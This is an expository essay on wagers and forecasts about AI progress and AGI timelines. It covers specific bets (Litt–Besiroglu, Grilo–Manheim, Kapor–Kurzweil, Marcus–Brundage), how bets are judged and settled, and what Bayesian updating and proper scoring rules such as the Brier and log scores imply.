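One trader on Besiroglu's market page thought the milestone and AGI were much closer together. The *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, so an AI that met the terms could match its annual output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the trader valued at more than all the mathematics people do in a year. The same AI could presumably design better AI, so the trader concluded that success would basically mean a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, was under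 way by 2030. On this view b is close to zero, and Besiroglu's side of the bet is nearly a bet on AGI.

Litt changed his mind in stages. In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, he commented that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025). By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. In a statement excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he said he had misjudged what existing models could do, and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

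On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced results that its unreleased model Astra had produced on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them. Litt conceded his bet within days. The *Annals* had not accepted any paper by an AI, and most of the ten problems lay outside number theory, but he expected the bet's terms to be met very soon.

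Litt told *Be Giant* that he had been wrong about the speed of progress and about what the milestone would mean. He had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper, which he now calls "definitely not true". The high-quality work models were doing in August covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. The models still lacked many human skills, but they were so far ahead in others that they could often manage without the missing ones.

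Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also separated the milestone from AGI. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he reported that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at an existing model's prices, though OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed. He called the model superhuman at advanced mathematics but said the consensus was that it was not AGI. He agreed, though he considered the opposite view totally valid. He thought people were partly moving the goalposts and partly discovering that their old tests had been poor evidence of general intelligence. Both explanations make it harder to learn about AGI timelines from a milestone, because bettors may revise a and b after seeing the result.

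### Unemployment in 2027

Economic measures are closer to what most people fear or hope AGI will do. According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, the writer Freddie deBoer gave this as a reason for challenging the blogger Scott Alexander to a bet in 2026. DeBoer offered to bet that the American economy would remain basically normal through February 2029, as judged by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. He thought that these indicators were more or less objective, while vague words such as AGI let people change their claims endlessly.

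*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate in* (Grilo, 2025) describes a simpler bet of this kind. The company Good Judgment gives the title "superforecaster" to people with excellent forecasting records. If monthly US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Vasco Grilo will give $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice in January 2028. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. The rate was 4% in 2024. Manheim would expect to break even if he thought there was a one-in-three chance of the average exceeding 8%.

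His reasoning was only partly based on shorter AI timelines. He was also pessimistic about economic policy under President Trump and thought a recession increasingly likely. If he gave AGI by 2027 a 20% chance, and thought high unemployment 60% likely with AGI and 27% likely without it, his credence in high unemployment would be about 34%. Someone who thought AGI impossible but a severe recession one-third likely would have almost the same credence. A bet on growth can partly avoid this problem by comparing output with its previous all-time peak, so that a rebound from a recession does not count, but unemployment caused by a recession looks much like unemployment caused by AI.

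Manheim called the odds close to fair and said he had bet mainly to put his pessimism on record. He also saw the bet as a hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he was right. If a dollar were worth one and a half times as much to him during high unemployment, he would break even at a credence of 25% instead of 33%. So even though the bet was on an ordinary economic milestone, a dollar was not worth the same to him in both outcomes.

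One commenter, Dan Keys, would rather see people make bets they think are very profitable. In his view, people who regard betting as a virtue may accept bets they do not expect to gain from, so observers learn less about how far apart the two sides are. In reply to a similar criticism, Manheim said he would have been happy to get better odds.

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, agreed with Grilo about 2027. He thought robots would not be ready and companies could afford to keep staff even after AI had overtaken them. He said 2029 could be different, but turned down Grilo's offer to bet $10,000 against his $5,000 on that year. Kwa also put the chance that world energy use would grow by 25% in a single year before 2035 at more than 25%. Grilo suggested betting $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, odds at which Kwa would break even if the chance were 25%. Kwa thought the bet favourable but declined, partly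 because he thought financial markets would probably give better odds on something so unlikely.

The evidence so far favours Grilo. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that Peter McCrory, who runs economic research at Anthropic, saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI by July 2026. A week later, Litt conceded because of Astra's results. AI could therefore reach one milestone years ahead of schedule while having no visible effect on another.

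### What an early concession reveals

Most losers concede only once the result is certain, so their concession is no evidence of what they believe. Caplan wrote on Econlib that his friend Ben Haller conceded a bet about Elizabeth Warren's run for president only after she had failed to win even the vice-presidential nomination. But Barnett conceded the 2030 version of his bet almost seven years early, and Litt conceded more than three years early.

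Conceding early costs the loser his remaining chance of winning multiplied by the whole pot, plus the interest he could have earned by paying later. If Barnett still thought he and Besiroglu had a 5% chance of winning the $2,000 in the 2030 bet, conceding cost the pair about $100. A 5% chance would have been worth $50 to Litt. These sums are small, and the damage to their reputations from conceding probably mattered more. In 2022, Barnett had publicly worried that losing would destroy his credibility.

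Litt's concession is the stronger evidence because he was the judge. He could have waited until 2030 and insisted on papers in number theory, and nobody could have overruled him. Someone who was sceptical only for show would have had good reason to do that.

Barnett also had a more mundane motive for conceding. Shortly before he did so, a reader suggested that a planned British supercomputer might soon decide the bet. Barnett replied that the milestone concerned the cost of one training run, not the cost of a machine. He then said he was thinking of paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory. Conceding may also have earned him some respect, since his audience admired people who bet and admit defeat.

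The best evidence of his sincerity is the series of probabilities he published. He said at the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, lowered his estimate of his chances in June 2022, announced in November that he would probably lose the whole thing, and paid four months later. The terms required none of these steps, and each embarrassed him a little.

A sincere concession covers only what the bet was about. Barnett's median for the transformation he cared about was still 2047, though he had brought it forward by more than twenty years. Litt accepted that models would soon write excellent papers, but still expected human mathematicians to have plenty to do. Their opponents may suspect them of redefining AGI to protect a view they are attached to. That suspicion is weak in Barnett's case, because in 2022, before he lost, he had already described the gap between benchmarks and economic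 change.

### How far one result should move an observer

One reader told Barnett that he had not updated enough. The reader argued that the bet had tested the claim that AI would become extremely dangerous between 2025 and 2029, and that Barnett should now believe the claim because it had passed.

Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after new evidence, shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose an observer starts with a 15% credence in AGI by 2030. She thinks at least two of the seven milestones are 95% likely to fall by then if AGI is coming, and 60% likely if it is not. When they fall, her credence rises to

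(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.60) = 22%

If no more than one milestone had been met, her credence would have dropped to 2%. The bet could provide strong evidence against short timelines but only weak evidence for them, because the milestones were likely to be met whether or not timelines were short.

The reader was right that the speed of the defeat mattered. Suppose the observer had given Barnett a 60% chance of being ready to concede by early 2023 if AGI was coming by 2030, and a 20% chance if it was not. His concession would then raise her credence in AGI by 2030 from 15% to 35%. That is a large change, but she would still think longer timelines more likely.

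The unemployment bet works the other way round. Suppose the same observer has a 15% credence in AGI by the end of 2027, and thinks average unemployment above 8% that year is 30% likely if AGI arrives by then and 10% likely otherwise. A rate below 8% would lower her credence only to 12%, because AGI might arrive by then without yet having put many people out of work. A rate above 8% would raise it to 35%, unless something else, such as a banking crisis, explained the high rate.

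Observers also use bets to judge the bettors, but a single result is even weaker evidence for this purpose. In the best-known example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon in 1980 that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, after inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. Many people took this as proof that Simon was right about natural resources, but a 2010 study by the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. If Simon had a 60% chance of winning when his theory was true and a 40% chance when it was false, his victory should have raised an undecided observer's confidence in the theory only from 50% to 60%.

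Caplan came close to losing a bet in a similar way. In 2008 he bet that no large member would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 30 days after the deadline. His readers still disagree about what this proved. One said the real dispute had been whether the union was about to collapse, so Caplan would have lost only on a technicality. Another replied that one departure was a very bad proxy for a collapse, and that both bettors had been overconfident in choosing it.

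How much a lost bet should change an observer's mind also depends on the odds. When Tyler Cowen lost a bet with Caplan about unemployment, a reader of Caplan (2016) noted that the bet had been worth taking if Cowen thought his chance of winning was above 9%. Suppose Cowen had an 85% chance of losing if his view of the economy was right and a 95% chance if it was wrong. His loss should then lower an undecided observer's confidence in his view only from 50% to 47%. Litt's loss at three to one is also unremarkable by itself. His statement that he had misjudged the models is much better evidence that he was wrong.

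Caplan's 24 straight wins are better evidence, but their weight, like that of his first 14, depends on the odds. If the bets were independent, and a good forecaster would win 60% of them and an ordinary one 50%, an undecided observer should be 99% sure that Caplan is a good forecaster. A reader of his blog suspected that he prefers bets he is very likely to win. If a good forecaster would win 97% of the bets and an ordinary one 95%, the observer should be only 62% sure. Another reader, on Econlib (2017), added that the bets cover many subjects, so a good record on politics may be weak evidence of his judgement about AI.

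The sceptics' losses also need to be counted carefully, because two of them had the same cause. Barnett and Besiroglu, Caplan, and Litt all underestimated how soon AI would do well on intellectual tests, but GPT-4 prompted both Barnett's concession and Caplan's change of mind in March 2023. Suppose an observer is undecided about whether sceptics systematically underestimate AI, and thinks they would lose 80% of such bets if they do and 50% if they don't. Three independent losses would make her 80% sure that they do. If she treats the two losses in March 2023 as a single event, she should be 72% sure. Even that figure applies only to exams and theorems, not to jobs or robots.

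## Terms and judges for deciding whether AGI has arrived

Bettors on AGI itself don't have to infer its arrival from exam scores or unemployment, but they do have to agree on what counts as AGI. In September 2026, people looking at the same system could not agree on that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man specified a test.

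The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang, using criteria it had published a year earlier. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies that label to a system that still needs close supervision. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin says "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark on which Astra earned one of its best scores, also declined to call Astra AGI.

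When Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March that AGI had been achieved, the test was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that few researchers accept that test. Huang had an obvious motive to exaggerate, because Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and expected to supply its next chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). But nobody can tell whether he was posturing until his claim has a definite meaning.

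Forecast dates also depend on the definition of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts published in 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gives a median of 2050 for an AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what people cost. Benaich grades his own forecasts each year and requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

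The 23-year gap between these dates may come entirely from different definitions of AGI. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 90% chance that an AI will build a billion-dollar company by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance that one will meet LEAP's definition by then. Alice calls the first achievement AGI, while Bob reserves the word for the second. If Alice bets on "AGI by the end of 2027" at even odds and Bob bets against it, each expects a 90% chance of winning. If they specify either test in the bet, they no longer have a reason to make it, because they both give that test the same probability of being met.

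### The wager on the Turing test

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Kurzweil treats the test as closely tied to AGI. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted both by 2029, and he still held to that date in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

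Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that judges hold typed conversations with computers and people. A computer shows human-level intelligence if the judges can't reliably tell it from a person. He left open how long the conversations should last and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out rules for both.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a middle-ground view. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses. The committee appoints three judges and three people, called foils, to compete against the computer. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, and all four may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

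- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- When each judge ranks the four from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two of the three foils.

The ranking is a demanding condition. Suppose the judges could not tell the computer from the people, so each ranked the four participants at random and called the lowest one a machine. The computer would pass only 56% of the time, because real people would often outrank it by luck.

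A session consists of at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the judges guessed, it would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time. The committee, on which the bettors hold two seats, has to decide the number. The bettors also have opposite interests in the choice of judges, since Kurzweil would do better with trusting amateurs and Kapor with people who know how language models fail.

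AI companies also generally train their assistants to say that they are AI, so such an assistant would quickly fail the test, however capable it was. Kurzweil is allowed to choose the computer, so he could enter one trained to pose as a person. It would also have to hide what it does better than people, because an instant answer to a graduate-level problem in any field would reveal that it is a computer.

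Kapor could fairly say that he made a bet about impersonation, since his published argument describes the essence of the test as whether a computer can impersonate a human. Kurzweil could answer that the rules allow changes if they conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. But while both men are available, both must sign any change, so Kapor can refuse. He could win because no system passed as human, even if AI already did most intellectual work. His side of the bet is therefore compatible with a short AGI timeline.

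Kurzweil has so far not read the terms leniently. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test in 2014, he posted a transcript that showed its weaknesses. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human. That result doesn't settle the wager either, because the terms require the committee's own judges to conduct eight hours of interviews each.

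Forecasts of the bet's result show how much a test's strictness matters. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the wager to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and 525 of them together gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass. At the same time, the site's median date for a computer to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which puts the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 only a little above 50%. Traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. That market pays out for him only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its price also reflects doubts about whether anyone will organise the test and how the committee will behave.

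### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, whose challenges to Elon Musk went unanswered, found an opponent in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. In the terms published by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by then:

1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
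2. read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. write biographies and obituaries up to the standard of the *New York Times*, with no invented facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert
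7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore breaks even at a credence of 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. If he privately gave himself a 60% chance, his expected result would be

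0.6 × $2,000 − 0.4 × $20,000 = −$6,800

Both men also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. This leaves the break-even point at 91% but can reduce the expected loss. If Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own, his expected loss at 60% falls to $3,400.

A credence of 91% is very high for this list. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, Brundage would have needed to think each one, including the prize-worthy novels, about 89% likely within three years. A reader who was himself optimistic about AI thought Marcus had got a good deal, because few people could do the tasks about books, films and discoveries. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, the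 bet would cost him $16,260 in expectation. He may really have been that confident, or he may have been willing to pay something to put his views on record. The terms describe the bet as a trackable test of his earlier statements.

The odds are very weak evidence of what Marcus believes. He expects to gain on average if he puts Brundage's chance of winning below 91%, so someone who thought Brundage 80% likely to win could have taken Marcus's side. Marcus added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. His own forecasts are more informative, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he ruled out AGI in both 2026 and 2027.

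### The tasks in late 2026

AI has come closest to meeting the bet's requirement on converting proofs into a form a computer can check. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The bet requires an AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which build on results in existing libraries of checked proofs. Given that restriction, a system that can handle the Riemann hypothesis would probably pass.

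The same proof and a second one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, are the best candidates for the task on scientific discovery. An internal OpenAI model produced the second proof, and Astra checked it. Judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, whether solving a famous problem shifts a paradigm, and whether Alpoge's part in the work was "little" human involvement.

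Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle video games without instructions, under standard test conditions. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. AGI Society notes that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn small games quickly, but the bet covers "almost any new video game", which includes long commercial games with fast action.

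The programming test depends on the word "bug-free". According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by early 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) and moved a very large game to a new system. These jobs would take a person weeks or months and probably far exceed 10,000 lines of code, but the agents did them "not perfectly". The agents also had very precise specifications, whereas the bet allows only a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert.

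The film, novel, obituary and legal brief tasks mostly test reliability. Language models can produce a decent example of each, and Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of passing the novel test before 2030. Marcus complained in September 2026 that models still make things up. One of his readers noticed that the terms don't say how often a system must succeed at a brief. If only one brief in fifty were flawless, supporters of Brundage and Marcus could disagree about whether the system had passed.

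The book and screenplay tasks look furthest from completion. *Hurtling through 2026* considered an easier creative milestone, an original text game with ten hours of first-rate play, written from a one-paragraph prompt. According to two AI models asked to check, nobody had met that milestone. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage wins only if it completes all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery.

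At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026 he put the number solved at "approximately zero". That was before the Riemann proof, and it is now hard to argue that the proof-conversion task is unsolved. Brundage does not appear to have commented on the bet since he signed it. Given the same evidence, a generous panel could already credit Brundage with seven or eight tasks, while a strict panel could credit him with one or two.

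After Huang's announcement, Marcus replied that it came with "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus cited the ten tasks instead of a definition of AGI he had helped write, which was based on the abilities of a well-educated adult. The accusation is only half fair. Marcus had put the tasks in writing almost two years earlier, and an opponent had signed them too. But the two agreed only that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, not that an AI passing fewer would fail to be AGI, and a well-educated adult would pass far fewer than eight.

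### Four ways to settle a bet

A fixed numerical test leaves the least to argue about afterwards. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) agreed that a crash has happened if two of three things occur by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion. Anyone can check these figures, but share prices could halve without meeting any of the three conditions, and many people would call that a crash. A well-informed bettor can also exploit a fixed test before the bet is made, by negotiating for a threshold he expects to favour him.

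Numerical terms can also be ambiguous. A bet on whether Astra would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been won or lost depending on whose software ran the test. Marcus, who favours demanding tests, argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good benchmark scores, even across many tasks, are not enough to establish general intelligence. A sceptic who holds that view can lose a bet on scores without changing his mind about AGI.

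A panel can correct for this by asking what the bettors meant. The judges for the ten tasks may consult anyone and take months to decide. They may credit AI with a task that no one has tried if a system could have done it by the end of 2027 for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They may also decide how general the system has to be. The terms rule out ten completely separate systems but leave open whether Claude's mathematics and Astra's games can count together.

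Because the judges have so much discretion, the choice of judges can affect who wins. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the panel, but their terms don't say what happens if they can't. A bettor who expected to lose could reject every judge whose idea of "Pulitzer-calibre" would hurt his case. Kurzweil and Kapor guarded against this by giving the Long Now Foundation the power to appoint judges. Naming the judges on the day of signing would be even safer, because neither side would yet know which standard would help it.

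Some bettors skip the panel and let one of the two parties decide, as Caplan does in his feast-or-famine bet with Karnofsky on world output, and as Litt did in his bet with Besiroglu. This takes little effort, and it works if the judge values his reputation more than the stake. The other party should still allow for bias. If Besiroglu trusted Litt completely, he needed a 25% chance of being right to break even. If he had seen a 10% chance that Litt would deny him a deserved win, he would have needed about 28%. Accepting such a bet therefore shows some trust in the opponent as well as some confidence in one's own forecast.

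The person who judges a bet may also write its definition of AGI. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof-checking system as well as he could. Such a program did not arrive on time, but under his definition a program that could only prove theorems would count as AGI.

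The bettors could instead ask a large group of forecasters to vote on whether AGI has arrived. A crowd is harder to bribe or bully than one judge, and it can consider evidence that nobody foresaw. But its members use their own definitions, so the result could reverse if popular opinion shifts or different people vote. Anyone with money on the result can vote for their own side. If voters are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, they have to guess what others will say, and a confident post by a famous executive may sway them more than a careful evaluation does. These problems would be much smaller in a vote on a narrow question, such as whether a particular legal brief contains an invented case.

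### What the signatures establish

Alice and Bob would have discovered that they agreed as soon as they tried to write terms. Marcus and Brundage were still willing to take opposite sides after writing theirs. They left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They specified the standard for obituaries, and they relaxed the mathematical task after Litt raised concerns about it. Each change removed a way for the bet to be decided by something they weren't arguing about.

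If neither man was paying for publicity, their signatures show that Brundage's credence in AI passing eight tasks by the end of 2027 was at least 91% and that Marcus's was at most 91%. By the day they signed, they had found a claim they disagreed on, but they may not have disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Brundage could have expected AI to pass eight tasks while still lacking some ability he considered essential to AGI, and Marcus could have expected AGI in 2028.

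## Proper scoring rules for probabilities and dates

A bet shows only whether a person's credence is above or below the probability implied by the odds. Brundage's signature, for example, is consistent with any credence from 91% to 100%. With a scoring rule, the forecaster states a probability, and a formula converts it into points or dollars once the outcome is known.

The most obvious formula scores a forecaster by the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. It rewards exaggeration, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a fair die. The chance of a six is about 17%. Someone who says 17% earns 0.72 points on average, but someone who says 5% earns 0.80. Similarly, a forecaster with a 60% credence in AGI by 2035 would expect 0.52 points for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying 100%.

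A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best possible expected score by reporting their own credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known strictly proper rule in 1950. It assigns a loss, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports probability q for an event loses (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it does not. Some works, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), also add the squared error for the event's absence, which doubles every loss.

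Let p be her credence. Her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report does not affect the last term, p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is zero if she reports her credence and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected loss.

The proof also shows that a false report raises the expected loss by the square of the difference between the reported probability and the believed one. A commentator who believes 10% but reports 50% adds 0.16 to his expected loss, while reporting 15% would add only 0.0025.

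The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is highest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. The log score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. Someone who said 0% gets minus infinity if the event happens, whereas the worst possible Brier loss is 1. Metaculus notes that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

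There are infinitely many other proper rules. Savage described them in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery made his description rigorous. For a strictly proper rule, a graph of an honest forecaster's expected score against her credence is a curve that bends upwards everywhere. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at that report. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, her expected score is the height of q's line at p. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so she expects a lower score than she would by reporting p.

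A proper scoring rule is also equivalent to a set of bets. Suppose a dealer sells tickets that pay out if AGI arrives, at every price from 1 to 99 cents per dollar of payout, with 2 cents of payout available at each price. A forecaster who reports 30% automatically buys all the tickets priced at 30 cents or less. She gains about 51 cents if AGI arrives and loses about 9 cents if it does not. Her Brier losses would be 0.49 and 0.09, so she gains about a dollar minus her Brier loss if AGI arrives, and loses about the amount of her Brier loss if it does not. The extra dollar doesn't depend on her report, so the bets and the Brier score give her the same incentives. The log score corresponds to a set with many more bets at prices near zero and near a dollar, so it distinguishes better between a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 1%.

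### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%" for an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 Olympiads that could win gold there under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and stood by that figure for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, some months after that year's contest. In a comment preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the*, Christiano called the two deadlines the largest point of confusion and hoped that the earlier one would decide the matter.

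Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" was also a problem because no scoring rule can score a minimum. Christiano invited him to publish a higher number if he had one, so that each would get the right amount of credit. Christiano emailed him and then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as gold-medal standard. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

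The table gives scores for both men, a reader who had posted 30%, and an imaginary forecaster who said 50%. Both scoring rules are written as losses, so lower is better, and the log score is in bits (logarithms to base 2).

| Forecast of gold | Brier loss, gold | Brier loss, no gold | Log loss, gold | Log loss, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Christiano) | 0.846 | 0.006 | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.706 | 0.026 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
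| 30% (a reader) | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano under both rules, but both scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. Yudkowsky led by exactly one bit on the log score because he gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have led by about an eighth of a bit. As in an ordinary bet, each could sincerely expect to gain. Based on their own probabilities, Christiano expected to lead by 0.04 bits on average, and Yudkowsky by 0.05.

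If the two forecasts express the two views well, one bit doubles the odds an observer should give the winner's view. An observer undecided between the two men would move to 67% for Yudkowsky. Christiano first endorsed an update of this size, then moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had studied the question carefully. The reader would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 51%.

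Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his timeline. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which again doubles the odds. This implies he thought gold by 2025 was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 than if it was not. People who bet on milestones rarely state this ratio, and publishing it beforehand makes the result harder to explain away.

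The scores don't show whether either man was sincere. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to state their real beliefs before the event, but a sincere forecast can still score badly if it is mistaken. In this case the only reward was what Christiano called epistemic credit.

### From one probability to a distribution over dates

A forecaster with an AGI timeline has a probability for every deadline: 5% by 2028, perhaps, 20% by 2031, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier losses for all these deadlines. If F(t) is her probability of AGI by time t, and AGI arrives at time x, her loss is

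∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ x])² dt

where 1[t ≥ x] is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the score to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler. The loss comes out in years. For someone who names a single date with certainty, it is simply the distance between that date and the right one.

The log score for dates uses the probability density at the date when AGI arrived, which is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to that year. The next table compares the two rules for three people who each spread their probability evenly over a period. The log scores use natural logarithms, and a higher log score is better.

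| Period | Years lost if AGI arrives in January 2032 | Log score | Years lost if AGI arrives in January 2036 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2047 | 2.9 | −3.0 | 1.7 | −3.0 |
| 2034 to 2038 | 3.3 | minus infinity | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| 2050 to 2070 | 24.7 | minus infinity | 20.7 | minus infinity |

If AGI arrives in 2032, the second person misses by two years and the third by eighteen, but both get the same log score because both gave that date no probability. The ranked score gives credit for being close. Some statisticians think a forecaster deserves credit only for the probability she put on what happened. Others, especially in meteorology, want near misses to count. Both rules are proper, so the choice between them affects how an honest forecaster ranks against others but not what she reports.

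Many public forecasters give only one year, and the best year to name depends on how listeners will judge it. A forecaster should name his median if they will measure how many years he was off, and his most likely year if they care only whether he got the year right. In 2022 Barnett could honestly have named either 2047, his median for a radical transformation, or the mid-2030s, which he thought most likely.

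### What can be scored before AGI arrives

A judge can score part of a timeline before AGI arrives, because each year that ends without AGI resolves the forecast for that date. Suppose that in January 2023 one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year if it had not arrived already, and another gave it 1%. The first forecaster's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 were then 10%, 19% and 27%, and the second's were about 1%, 2% and 3%. AGI did not arrive in those years, at least on demanding definitions, so their Brier losses add up to 0.12 for the first forecaster and 0.001 for the second.

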